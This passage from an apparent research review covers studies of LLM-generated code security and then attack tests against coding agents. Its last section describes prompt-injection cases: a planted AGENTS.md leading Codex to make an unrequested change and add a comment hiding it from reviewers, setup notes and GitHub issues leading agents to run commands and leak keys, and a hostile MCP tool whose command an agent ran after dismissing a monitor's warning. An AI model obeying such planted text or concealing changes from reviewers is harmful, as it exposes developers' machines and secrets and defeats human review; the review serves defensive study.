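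*Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback* (Sriram, Pandita and colleagues, 2026) combined three kinds of external feedback. A compiler reported code that would not build, CodeQL reported security flaws, and KLEE performed symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and works out which values would lead the code down each path, so it can find failures that ordinary tests miss. The model had up to three attempts to pass all three checks. The system also stored successful repairs and added similar ones to later prompts.

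The experiment covered 3,242 short C and C++ programs written by two small models. The table gives the share of programs with each kind of error.

| Error | CodeLlama-7B before | After | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 49.71% | 28.72% | 39.79% | 20.43% |
| Critical security defect | 58.55% | 22.19% | 36.35% | 1.45% |
| Fails the KLEE checks | 19.98% | 12.18% | 60.09% | 5.72% |

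These are much larger improvements than Datta and colleagues found, but the results are hard to compare because the programs, models and scanners all differed. Sriram and colleagues also did not test the tools without the stored repairs.

The final figure of 1.45% for DeepSeek-Coder also sounds better than it is. About a fifth of its final programs did not compile, and most of these (at least 19% of all final programs) still counted as free of critical security defects.

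In both studies, the scanner that guided the revisions also judged the results. The models could revise their code to satisfy that scanner's rules, but neither they nor the researchers could see flaws the rules did not cover. A second scanner, or tests that imitate attacks, would have given a more reliable measure.

### Revision without outside information

Two other studies started with sound code and asked models to keep changing it. For *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) chose ten samples of C and Java code for tasks such as file handling and password storage. They used several tools and expert review to check that the samples had no known vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then revised each sample ten times under each of four prompt styles, producing 400 versions. For each revision, the model received the previous version of the code and a new request,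 but no report on the code's security.

*SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (Chen, Bian and colleagues, March 2026) used nearly the same design with 24 samples in Python and Java, all of which began with security checks in place. GPT-4o produced 96 chains of ten revisions each. Based on counts from the scanner Semgrep, 43.7% of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they began with. The table compares the four styles of prompt in the two studies.

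| Request in each round | Distinct vulnerabilities, Shukla and colleagues | Chains that ended worse, Chen, Bian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 52.8% |
| Improve performance | 124 | 38.2% |
| "Improve" the code, with no details | 67 | 44.5% |
| Improve security | 38 | 28.6% |

If each style had 24 chains, the percentages in the last column don't correspond to whole numbers of chains, so they are best read as approximate. The ranking of the styles is more informative. In both studies, requests for new features harmed security the most and requests for better security harmed it the least, but even the security requests introduced vulnerabilities.

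The detailed cases in the first study show how this happens. When GPT-4o had to make a memory function faster, it removed a bounds check in the first round, and by the seventh it had written its own memory system with several serious errors. Under the security prompts, it often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions or added layers of protection that did not fit together. Still, 27% of the rounds with security prompts made the code safer on balance, mostly in the first three rounds.

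Shukla and colleagues found an average of 2.1 vulnerabilities per sample in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven, and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. The abstract reports a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the results section does not show where that figure comes from.

Both designs made a decline likely. Code that starts without known flaws can only stay the same or get worse, and a model asked to change something in every round cannot leave good code alone. Any programmer can also make mistakes when adding features, and neither study had people make the same changes for comparison. The results are a reason for caution about long chains of unattended revision, but they are weaker evidence about a single review of a first draft.

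### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the studies started with different code. About 29% of Datta and colleagues' initial drafts were insecure, so revision had many flaws to remove and fewer secure programs to damage. Shukla and colleagues started with no insecure drafts. Even if the model behaved identically in both studies, the review arithmetic would predict improvement in the first and decline in the second. However, the models also had different information.

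In both kinds of experiment, the first round of revision helped most. It produced about 70% of the improvement that Datta and colleagues measured, and Self-Refine's gains in program speed followed the same pattern. Once the easy flaws are gone, more rounds mostly add chances to damage the code. Datta and colleagues therefore advise further revision only for programs that the scanner still flags. Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds before a person reviews the code.

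Model strength doesn't have a consistent effect on the results. In the scanner experiment by Datta and colleagues, the Qwen model had the best first drafts and gained the most, 11.6 percentage points, while the weakest model gained 4.2. Sriram and colleagues found nearly the opposite, as the smaller model's code ended up far cleaner than the larger one's. When Chen, Bian and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5-Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, only 4.2% to 10.5% of chains got worse. This repeat counted only critical and high-severity vulnerabilities, so the much lower figures don't show that these models degrade code less than GPT-4o does.

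Chen, Bian and colleagues also ran the most useful comparison of feedback, because it kept the model (GPT-5-Nano) and the starting code the same and changed only the safeguard. They measured the results with Semgrep and with a review by Claude Opus 4.5, which looked for weakened defences that a scanner might miss. The table gives the share of chains that ended worse by each measure.

| Safeguard during revision | Worse according to Semgrep | Worse according to Claude Opus 4.5 |
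|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Self-Refine | 11.5% | 10.4% |
| Reject changes that fail the tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Reject changes with new Semgrep warnings | 0.0% | 20.8% |
| Reject both | 0.0% | 12.5% |
| The full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS system | 0.0% | 2.1% |

Self-Refine made almost no difference by either measure. Rejecting changes that raised new Semgrep warnings guaranteed a perfect result on Semgrep's measure, but the other reviewer found more weakened code than with no safeguard. In one case, the model responded to a request to simplify the code by deleting a function that validated user input. Semgrep gave no warning because the code still used parameterised queries. The deletion may not have made an attack possible, but it removed a layer of defence.

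The total number of changed lines was almost the same with the scanner (71,348) as without it (71,998), which does not support the paper's suggestion that passing the scan led the model to attempt larger rewrites. Chance could also explain the difference between 12.5% and 20.8%, which is 12 chains against 20 if each method ran on 96 chains, as the percentages suggest. The reviewing model can also be wrong, and the researchers confirmed only three example cases by hand.

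The full system did best because it records the functions and patterns that protect the code and rejects any revision that removes them. The drawback is that it completed only 77% of the requested changes. For `get_upload`, it could record the comparison between the resolved path and the upload folder, then block a revision that deleted it. A first draft that lacked the comparison would be harder to catch. The system's file-handling rules require code to normalise every path, which means working out where the `..` parts lead, but a normalised path can still lie outside the upload folder.

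## Tests of whether the finished code is secure

Security benchmarks test only the finished code, whereas the revision experiments tracked how code changed from one round to the next. Each task describes a feature that is easy to build unsafely, and the researchers attack or inspect the resulting code. The description rarely mentions security, because developers seldom mention it when they ask for a feature such as `get_upload`.

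An early example is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues. They had GitHub Copilot, then a one-shot completion tool, write code for 89 scenarios in Python, C and the chip-design language Verilog, according to *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025). *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 40% of the completions were vulnerable. The model is now five years old. The figure measures only security, because the study had no functional tests.

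### Why benchmarks test function and security together

Useless code can score well on a test that measures only security, as with the model that wrote only comments. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) found a similar case in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*. A small model wrote a working program with a path traversal flaw. When they repeated the task with the constrained decoding method of Fu and colleagues, which steers a model towards safer code, the model wrote only the import statements and the first line of a function.

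Most newer benchmarks therefore report secure-pass@1, which is the product of two quantities:

secure-pass@1 = pass@1 × s,

where s is the share of working programs that also pass the security test. The product can rise without any improvement in s. If half of a model's programs work and 60% of those are safe, the score is 30%. An agent that gets 80% of its programs to work, with the same 60% safe, scores 48%. It has produced more safe programs, but also more programs that work and are vulnerable (32% of all tasks instead of 20%).

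The security test can be a scanner or an attack on the running program. In *A.S.E 2.0*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 28,984 generated programs that worked. The scanners missed 40% of the programs that an attack could exploit and flagged 27% of those that withstood the attack. A program that survives one attack may still be vulnerable to another. For 40 tasks, the researchers wrote three variants of the original attack, and at least one variant succeeded against 7.3% of the programs that had survived the original.

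### SecRepoBench: filling gaps in C and C++ projects

SecRepoBench, a benchmark by Shen and colleagues, has 318 tasks from 27 projects and covers 15 CWE types. Each task starts from a function in which a developer once fixed a vulnerability. The researchers blanked out the lines around the fix, and the system has to fill the gap using a description of only what the code should do. They also renamed a variable in each function because some models had reproduced the developers' version word for word.

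The study tested 29 standalone models and 15 agents, which combined seven of those models with OpenHands, Aider or Claude Code. The standalone models' secure-pass@1 scores ranged from 5.0% for Llama 3.1 8B to 39.3% for GPT-5. Each agent scored higher than its model alone. The table shows the pairs for Aider and OpenHands in percent. The last three columns give s, which is secure-pass@1 divided by pass@1.

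| Model | secure-pass@1, alone | In Aider | In OpenHands | s, alone | In Aider | In OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.3 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 73 | 73 | 64 |
| OpenAI o3 | 32.4 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 68 | 71 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.1 | 45.6 | 43.7 | 60 | 81 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2 | 43.4 | 42.8 | 62 | 67 | 64 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.7 | 39.0 | 29.3 | 64 | 66 | 59 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.4 | 45.3 | 47.5 | 57 | 65 | 68 |
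| OpenAI o4-mini | 24.5 | 39.0 | 37.1 | 67 | 67 | 63 |

The fifteenth pair is Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, which reached 50.3%, with s rising from 60% to 68%.

Averaged over the 15 pairs, secure-pass@1 rose by 13.7 percentage points, but s, the share of working code that was secure, rose only from about 64% to 67%. Most of the gain came from getting more code to work. Pass@1 rose by 18.3 points on average, which would have raised secure-pass@1 by 11.7 points even if s had stayed at 64%.

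For the two strongest models, s moved in opposite directions. In OpenHands, GPT-5's working code was less safe on average than the code it wrote alone (64% versus 73%), while o3's was slightly safer (70% versus 68%). Neither difference is well established. GPT-5 produced 172 working programs alone and 253 in OpenHands, and with samples this small, a drop of this size could still be chance. The agent also solved tasks that the model alone could not, and safe code may be harder to write for those tasks.

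GPT-5 alone wrote code that worked but was vulnerable on 14.8% of the tasks, and in OpenHands it did so on 28.3%. The increase matters to developers who merge whatever passes the tests. Broken code gets noticed, but the agent had turned much of it into working code that nobody has an obvious reason to check again.

Shen and colleagues used the agents' logs to explain the odd results of two of the pairs. GPT-4.1 gained only 1.6 points in OpenHands because it could not handle the harness's editing tool and repeated the same failing call until the run ended. Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Aider did check for some vulnerabilities, such as reads beyond the end of an array, which explains its s of 81%. But it also added needless checks and changes, and 21% of its code did not compile.

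Code from the best agent, o3 in OpenHands, still failed to compile on 27 tasks, usually because it used a variable or field that does not exist. When the agent's code worked but was vulnerable, the usual cause was a missing check. In one task from hunspell, a spell-checking program, the developers' fix compares an index with the length of a word before using the index. Standalone o3 and the agent both left out that comparison, even though the agent had access to the surrounding code.

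The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because the standalone models saw only the five retrieved functions. The experiment had no intermediate version, such as a single reply from a model given better-chosen code, so it cannot separate the effect of the loop from the effect of more context.

A model's score on SecRepoBench does not predict its score on writing a program from scratch. BaxBench, by Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025), has models write complete server programs from a description and attacks the programs with exploits that experts wrote by hand. According to Shen and colleagues, GPT-5 without an agent scored 53.8% on BaxBench and 39.3% on SecRepoBench. Its BaxBench score was slightly higher than the best agent's score on SecRepoBench. Some models also ranked differently on the two benchmarks. For example, Claude Sonnet 3.5 did better than DeepSeek-V3 on BaxBench but worse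 on SecRepoBench.

### DualGauge: a written description and nothing else

SecRepoBench gives an agent a project to explore, but the benchmark by Patir and colleagues does not. Each of its 307 tasks is a description in plain English, with no code or function signature. Each task has about six functional and six security tests, which the system never receives. Ten models and three agents attempted every task in Python, C++ and JavaScript. The table gives pass@1 and secure-pass@1 in percent for the agents and for the two direct models closest to them.

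| System | Python: works | Works and secure | C++: works | Works and secure | JavaScript: works | Works and secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 38.6 | 14.8 | 19.8 | 8.4 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 46.7 | 24.3 | 15.1 | 8.9 | 23.4 | 13.5 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.4 | 27.3 | 9.5 | 12.9 | 5.0 | 14.2 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, direct | 33.9 | 10.2 | 19.2 | 5.0 | 24.3 | 7.0 |
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 21.7 | 4.9 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 10.6 | 2.0 |

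Two of the three agents did worse than a comparable direct model in every language. Averaged over the languages, Claude Code produced working and secure code for 2.8% of the tasks, while the same model answering directly managed 7.4%. (The paper's text gives 6.3% for the direct model, which does not match its own table.)

The other two agents, Codex and OpenHands, both ran on GPT-5.4, but the only direct results to compare them with are for GPT-5. Codex's lead could therefore come from the newer model rather than from the loop. The newer model does not explain OpenHands's result, which was worse than GPT-5's direct result. The gap between Codex and OpenHands is also far larger than the gaps that most whole-harness comparisons found on ordinary programming tasks.

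Patir and colleagues attribute the losses to a lack of feedback. The agents used more than half of their actions to list directories, look for an `AGENTS.md` and update task lists, none of which helps in an empty folder. When they did test their code, they ran tests they had written themselves. If a path check was incomplete, the agent's own tests were usually incomplete in the same way, so they passed and the agent stopped. Most repairs addressed setup problems, such as a server that would not start or a missing import. OpenHands revised its code on only 15% of the Python problems, and on those it fell even further behind Codex.

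The low scores partly reflect errors in output format. In a sample of 15 functional failures, 14 had the computation right but the output in the wrong form, such as wrapped in extra JSON or with a different type of error. A person who asked for the program might have accepted several of these. In a real project, the user could also show an agent the expected format, or the agent could find it in the existing tests.

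A model, GPT-5 nano, judges whether each program is secure based on the code, the attack and a record of the lines that ran. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in 271 of 307 cases. The model is instructed to count a program as insecure if it lacks an explicit security control, even when the attack fails for some other reason. This rule conflicts with the paper's description of the test, in which any defence counts if the attack fails, and it makes the test stricter than the crash test in SecRepoBench.

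The most common security failure was a defence that covered only part of the problem. Nine of ten sampled failures in handling input included some kind of guard. In one case, three models wrote programs that had to stay inside a folder. One program rejected `../../etc/passwd` and another worked out the full path and checked it, and both passed. The third relied on `os.path.join`, as the unsafe `get_upload` does. In Python, if the second part of the path starts with a slash, `os.path.join` discards the first part without warning. A request for `/etc/passwd` therefore escapes the upload folder, and a guard that only looks for `..` would not catch it.

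Drawing several answers from GPT-5 without an agent did better than most of these agents. When Patir and colleagues drew five answers per task, the chance that at least one was both correct and secure averaged 23.7%, compared with 10.3% for a single answer. Codex averaged 15.6% across the three languages. But a developer benefits from the five answers only with tests that can identify a correct and secure one.

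### CASE-Bench: what the agents looked at

Both studies suggest that agents work on function more than on security, but neither measured what the agents read. Yu and colleagues measured this with CASE-Bench, a benchmark of 145 tasks drawn from real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects and seven languages. As in SecRepoBench, the researchers removed the vulnerable region (a median of ten lines) and tested the replacement with functional tests and a working attack. For every task, two experts also marked code elsewhere in the project that shows how to write the missing part safely, such as a function that checks permissions or a bounds check in a neighbouring routine. The researchers call such code a safeguard.

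In one task, the security of GPT-5.4's code depended on whether the model was shown an example of the check it needed. The GIF reader in libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library, had a flaw that made the program divide by zero when an image had a width of zero. The task description covers reading the width and height but doesn't mention that they could be zero. The library's readers for other image formats reject zero. Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 several different selections of code from the project. With four selections that lacked such a check, the model's code passed all the functional tests, but the zero-width image broke it in every run. A fifth selection happened to include the reader for Targa images, which has the check. GPT-5.4 copied the check, and its code was secure in every run.

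The test used one-shot generation with retrieved code, which let the researchers change one thing at a time. Across six models, code written with only the target file as context was correct and secure in 12.6% of cases. Adding exactly the marked safeguards and the path of the untrusted data raised this to 24.8%. Filling the prompt with up to 128,000 tokens of the project's code gave 12.1%, so adding more code was not enough to improve the results.

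Existing code in the project can also make the generated code less secure. In 74 tasks, the project contained another function with the same weakness. When the researchers added one of these functions to a prompt that already included the safeguard, the share of working but exploitable code rose by 6.3 percentage points. Irrelevant code of the same length raised it by 0.6 points. In the upload project, the agent read `save_upload` before it wrote `get_upload`, so it may follow `save_upload` in either checking paths or leaving the check out.

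Each of the three agents attempted every task three times, for a total of 1,305 trajectories. The agents could explore and run the whole project but edit only the removed region, with a limit of 50 steps and two dollars. Yu and colleagues compared the agents with the best one-shot method for the same model.

| System | Works | Works and secure | Safeguard among the code it read | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
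| One reply, Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 17.9% | 22% | $0.09 |
| SWE-agent, Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7% | 16.6% | 29% | $1.08 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 74.0% | 18.4% | 36% | $1.41 |
| One reply, GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 17.0% | 19% | $0.05 |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 71.0% | 16.1% | 27% | $0.91 |

The agents' code worked more often than the one-shot methods' code, but the share that was also secure was about the same. The one-shot methods were allowed 8,000 tokens of the project. The agents read 16 to 26 times that much but came across the safeguard in only 27% to 36% of runs. They often missed it because they searched mainly for functionality. About 71% of their queries named something functional, such as a file format, and 9% named a security concept.

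The agent produced secure, working code in 34.5% of the runs where it read the safeguard and used it, 15.8% of those where it read the safeguard but ignored it, and 12.7% of those where it never came across it. It ignored the safeguard in 41% of the runs where it read it, so the success rate across all runs that reached the safeguard was about 27%. If reading the safeguard caused the whole difference, an agent that always found it would raise its success rate from about 17% to 27% and still fail most of the tasks. The true effect could be smaller, because agents may find safeguards more often on easy tasks. The one-shot experiments, where the researchers chose what the model read, at least support the direction of the effect.

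Some security rules are hard to apply even when the prompt includes the right code. In OpenEMR, a medical records system, the page for changing a patient's record lacked a permission check. The correct permission appears only in a seemingly unrelated file that displays part of the patient page, while the neighbouring pages have no check. When the prompt included only the target file, none of 18 generations was secure. When it included the marked safeguard, 12 were secure, and four others checked the permission only after processing the request.

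### Larger tasks and newer agents

People now ask agents to do much more than fill a ten-line gap. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests for real Python projects. The tasks cover 79 CWE types, and the developers' own solutions average 175 lines. In each case, a developer had first built the feature with a vulnerability and later fixed the vulnerability. Of the 12 combinations of harness and model tested, SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet produced working code most often, for 57% of the requests. Only 11.8% of its solutions were both working and secure, so roughly four out of five working features were vulnerable.

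Warning the agent about security weaknesses did not solve the problem. Zhao and colleagues had the agent name the likely weakness before it started, and also tried giving it the correct CWE type. Security improved, but functional correctness fell by 7 points. The drop resembles that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Aider, where extra caution broke working code.

SecureVibeBench, formerly called SecureAgentBench, has 105 C and C++ tasks covering 11 CWE types, and the average solution is 42.5 lines. According to *SecureVibeBench* (2025), the tasks put an agent in the situation in which a developer originally introduced the vulnerability. The evaluation also looks for flaws the developer didn't introduce, which replaying one known attack would miss.

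In October 2026, Wu and colleagues published the most recent of these tests, which uses much stronger models. They turned each of 150 vulnerabilities into three tasks: missing functions (155 lines on average), whole files (1,782 lines) and a large part of the project (4,120 lines). Six agents, including Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attempted all 450 tasks, with up to 500 turns per task and no network access. They could build and run the project but could not see the functional and security tests.

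Between 73.6% and 91.3% of the solutions worked, depending on the agent. The best agent, with Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks, and the others for 16.4% to 24.7%. Somewhere between 27% and 34% of Fable 5's working code was therefore secure. Longer runs did not produce safer code, and the agents almost never handled weaknesses that depend on an unwritten policy. Code for larger tasks worked less often but was no less secure.

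The best model solved all three versions of a vulnerability in only 12% of cases, and Wu and colleagues conclude that success at one size rarely carries over to the others. That seems a little too strong. A model that succeeds on about a quarter of the tasks at each size would solve all three versions in less than 2% of cases if its successes were unrelated, and in about 25% if they were perfectly consistent. The 12% result falls between these, which suggests that success partly carries over.

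Neither SusVibes nor the benchmark by Wu and colleagues has a one-shot baseline in its main results, so they measure how safe agents' code is but not whether the loop makes it safer. Their failure rates also don't apply to everyday programming, because the tasks come from places where a vulnerability is known to have occurred, and Wu and colleagues deliberately favoured harder cases when choosing from the public ones.

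The way the tasks were chosen also rules out a simple comparison with people. The researchers picked features that the original developers had failed to write securely, so those developers would score zero. An agent that writes 12% or 25% of the features securely has done better than those developers did on these tasks, but it may not do better than programmers in general. A fair comparison would need programmers who had never seen the projects to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.

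### Why the results differ

Three of the studies compared Claude Code with the same model answering directly, so this comparison shows the disagreement most clearly. The DualGauge figures are averages over its three languages.

| Benchmark and model | What the direct model received | Works: direct, agent | Works and secure: direct, agent | s: direct, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecRepoBench, Sonnet 4.5 | Five retrieved functions | 52.2%, 74.5% | 31.1%, 50.3% | 60%, 68% |
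| CASE-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 | Code that Claude Code had picked out | 66.9%, 74.0% | 17.9%, 18.4% | 27%, 25% |
| DualGauge, Opus 4.7 | The same description as the agent | 25.8%, 12.2% | 7.4%, 2.8% | 29%, 23% |

Part of the difference comes from the baselines. In CASE-Bench, the direct model received code that Claude Code had selected with its own search tools. The agent therefore had little advantage in context, and its remaining advantage was mostly that it could edit, run and revise. Yu and colleagues also chose the direct method with the best security score out of eleven. The best of eleven noisy scores tends to be too high by chance, so the agent's true gain may be slightly larger than half a point. SecRepoBench gave the direct model much weaker context, so the agent's gain there includes the full benefit of better context.

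The kind of feedback an agent gets also matters. In a C or C++ project, the compiler rejects invented names, and the agent can correct them. This raises the share of code that works, which is the factor in the product that changed most on SecRepoBench. An agent starting in an empty folder gets no such corrections, and on DualGauge Claude Code produced less working code than the same model without the harness. Patir and colleagues do not extend their conclusion from empty folders to existing projects.

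The effect of extra working code on the joint score depends on the tasks. On SecRepoBench, about two-thirds of the code that works is also safe, so each additional working program raises the joint score by a good fraction. On CASE-Bench, about a quarter is. Claude Code produced 7.1 points more working code than the direct model there. At the direct model's rate, that would have added nearly 2 points of secure code, but the agent gained only 0.5. The benchmarks may differ partly because of their attacks. SecRepoBench replays one input that crashed the original program, and a rewritten function can contain the same mistake in a form that this input doesn't trigger.

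In all these studies, the agents could learn at most whether their code worked. No test they could run was sure to fail if the code lacked a security check.

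## Attack tests against coding agents

An attack test targets the coding agent itself. Researchers place hostile text where the agent will read it, then check whether the agent does something its user never asked for, such as running a command or opening a file of keys. A benchmark that examines only the finished code would give full marks to an agent that wrote a flawless `get_upload`, even if the agent also sent the developer's passwords to a stranger in the same run.

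### A catalogue of attacks

Maloyan and Namiot's January 2026 survey sorts attacks on coding agents by how the malicious input arrives, what form it takes, and whether it persists or spreads. The input can come directly from the user, indirectly from project files, documentation, issues or web pages, or through the protocols that connect agents to outside tools. It can be ordinary wording, code whose meaning misleads the model, or an image or sound. Some attacks end with a single run, some persist in the agent's settings or memory, and some copy themselves into other projects.

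The abstract of Maloyan and Namiot's paper gives 42 attack techniques from 78 studies, although the introduction gives 31. They did not rerun any of the attacks, but they cite a benchmark in which more than 85% of attacks compromised at least one major product. That figure includes attacks that worked on only one product, so it is not the chance that an attack succeeds against a particular agent.

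In *Takedown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested eight widely used agent products, whose names they withheld while the makers dealt with their reports. Every agent had at least one route by which an outsider's text could reach the model. In five of the eight, with default settings, the researchers could run any command without the user's approval. In four of those five, they could also steal files from anywhere on the computer. Three of the eight would read files outside the project folder without asking, which is much the same mistake as in the unsafe `get_upload`.

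These figures count products with a complete path from hostile text to damage and do not measure how often an attempt succeeds. When the paper appeared, two of the 15 issues on the researchers' list had led to fixes with public vulnerability numbers. The products' makers dismissed some other reports as intended behaviour, largely because the user starts the attack by searching the web or copying a project. Lee and colleagues object that developers do both every day.

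### Files that come with a project

Guidance files such as `AGENTS.md` are unusually useful to an attacker because the harness presents them to the model as instructions. Maloyan and Namiot describe AIShellJack, a 2025 framework for testing code editors with built-in agents. It placed hostile guidance files in projects and used 314 attack texts. Success rates ranged from 41% (attempts to gain lasting access) to 84% (attempts to steal data). These rates apply only once a developer has opened the attacker's project.

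NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes an attack through a malicious software library. The company's security team wrote the library, included it in a small project, and then asked Codex for a minor edit. When the project was built, the library created an `AGENTS.md` file containing hostile instructions. Codex, which could edit the project and open a pull request but had no internet access, followed them. It made a change nobody had requested and added a comment meant to keep that change out of the summary that reviewers would read.

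OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack does not add much risk beyond that of a compromised library, which NVIDIA openly states is a precondition. OpenAI's conclusion is largely right, because a hostile library already runs its own code during the build and usually inside the finished program as well. But the agent adds some risk by putting the unwanted change in the project's own source code, where it would survive the library's removal and looks like part of the work the developer asked for.

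*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published in June by 0DIN, Mozilla's security research network, describes an attack that requires less of the attacker. Hall and Engelbrecht asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded public project running. It read normal-looking setup notes and an error message. Claude Code could run shell commands with the developer's permissions, and by following the notes it gave the attacker remote control of the computer and access to any keys stored in its environment. The harmful command arrived over the network during setup and was not in any of the project's files. Hall and Engelbrecht report neither a success rate nor a reply from Anthropic.

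A developer who followed the same notes by hand would also have lost control of the computer, so the test does not show that an agent is easier to fool than a person. The agent mainly removes a chance to notice the attack. Someone doing the setup by hand might have stopped at an unfamiliar script, but this developer saw only two reassuring lines of output. Hall and Engelbrecht also write that one link "hits everyone who opens it with Claude Code", but a single demonstration cannot establish that.

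In July 2026, the AI Now Institute reported that its researchers had got Claude Code and Codex to run hostile code in modes where the software decides which commands need a person's approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Maloyan and Namiot had rated Claude Code the least vulnerable of five products in January, partly because it requires confirmation for sensitive actions. Their rating is therefore weak evidence of how safe Claude Code is for a user who has switched to automatic approval.

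### Issues that reach an agent before a person

Many projects run an agent automatically whenever someone files an issue or proposes a change, so an attacker doesn't have to persuade a developer to download anything. Elad Meged of Novee Security tested this arrangement on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's own public projects, using the companies' default configurations, according to Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026). Novee presented the results at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026.

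The untrusted text was an issue or a proposed change that anyone could submit. The agents ran inside workflows that had access keys and, in some cases, permission to change the project. The table draws on Help Net Security and on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026).

| Product | Flaws found | What an attacker could do | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
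| Claude Code | 3 | Run commands, read files, steal keys and access tokens | Bounties and patches over several rounds |
| Gemini CLI | 1 | Steal keys and tokens, and potentially alter Gemini CLI's own public code | A fix, and an advisory with the highest severity score, 10.0 |
| Codex | 1 | Leave instructions that later agent runs would follow | A fix before publication |

Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection "was just the delivery mechanism" and that the flaws were in the harness. In one chain, the harness approved a command because it looked safe, then published the output by default. Each decision was reasonable, but together they exposed secrets. Gemini CLI's harness failed to enforce the operator's restriction when the command ran. Since no current model reliably ignores hostile text, the harness has to remain secure even when the model follows it.

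The repeated rounds with Anthropic also show how an attacker learns from patches. According to Meged, each patch closed the hole he had reported, but he could also see from it what the company now blocked, so he knew where to look next. By the last round he was recovering secrets through a channel that none of the earlier fixes had closed. He does not think the fixes were careless, but he objects that paying for one bug at a time makes a design weakness look like a series of separate, solved problems.

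Novee counted more than 100 public projects with similar configurations, according to SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues*. The count covers projects that may be exposed, whether or not anyone has attacked them. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) describes a case in which attackers did use this kind of path.

### Connected tools and plugins

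Agents can also read hostile text from their own tools. Many connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard, and anyone can publish such a service. In *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) assumed that a developer had already connected a tool that the attacker controlled. They asked six agents, all of which could run commands on the developer's computer, to write a maze game. They counted an attack as successful if the agent called its command tool with the attacker's command.

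The researchers tailored the attack to each product, using details they had extracted from its hidden system prompt. They later repeated the tests with releases and models from 2026, so this is one of the few studies that separate the effect of a newer agent from that of a newer model. The table gives success rates in percent, each from up to ten attempts. A dash marks a combination they did not test.

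| Agent | Older release, Sonnet 4.5 | Newer release, Sonnet 4.5 | Newer release, Sonnet 4.6 | Newer release, GPT-5.5 | Newer release, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 100 | 100 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Windsurf | 90 | 100 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Cursor | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Claude Code | 70 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Trae | – | – | – | 0 | 100 |
| Copilot | 20 | – | – | – | – |

Cursor and Claude Code became much safer even though the model stayed the same. Xie and colleagues attribute this to a redesign in which the model at first sees only the names of the connected tools, not their full descriptions. They call the redesign decisive. They also write that agents without it remain exposed whatever model they use, but their own results contradict this. Cline and Windsurf lacked the redesign, yet the attack never worked on either with Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7. With Gemini 3.1 Pro,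 the attack always worked on Cline, Windsurf and Trae, and it worked in 30% of attempts on Cursor. Against this attack, a resistant model was enough without the redesign, which mattered most when the model was weak.

A separate safety check did not always help. In a trial on the older Claude Code, a smaller model correctly flagged the attacker's command as unsafe, but the main model treated the warning as a false alarm and ran the command.

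These rates apply only if the developer has connected the hostile tool. Xie and colleagues defend this assumption with a survey of 67,057 MCP services, in which they found 516 cases where an outsider could take over an existing listing. That is less than 1% of the services, but registries do little vetting, so an attacker can also publish a new listing.

Plugins raise the same problem without any hostile text. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) reports a flaw that the security firm AIR found in May in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. Each agent could lock a plugin to a version that someone had reviewed, but none checked that the code it fetched was that version. An attacker who controlled the plugin could therefore swap in other code and gain the same access as the employee running the agent. AIR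 had working attacks against all four products.

Anthropic and OpenAI released patches. By mid-September Microsoft had not, and Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of fixing it. The attack fails on three of the products if the plugin is hosted on GitHub. A lower injection rate would not have prevented the attack, because it doesn't depend on the model making a mistake.

### How to read an injection rate

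A demonstration shows that an attack worked on one version of a product with particular settings. It does not show how often the attack would work on other people's computers, or whether attackers have used it. Published demonstrations are also a skewed sample, because researchers seldom write up the agents they failed to break and, as Maloyan and Namiot point out, skilled attackers may never disclose their successful attacks.

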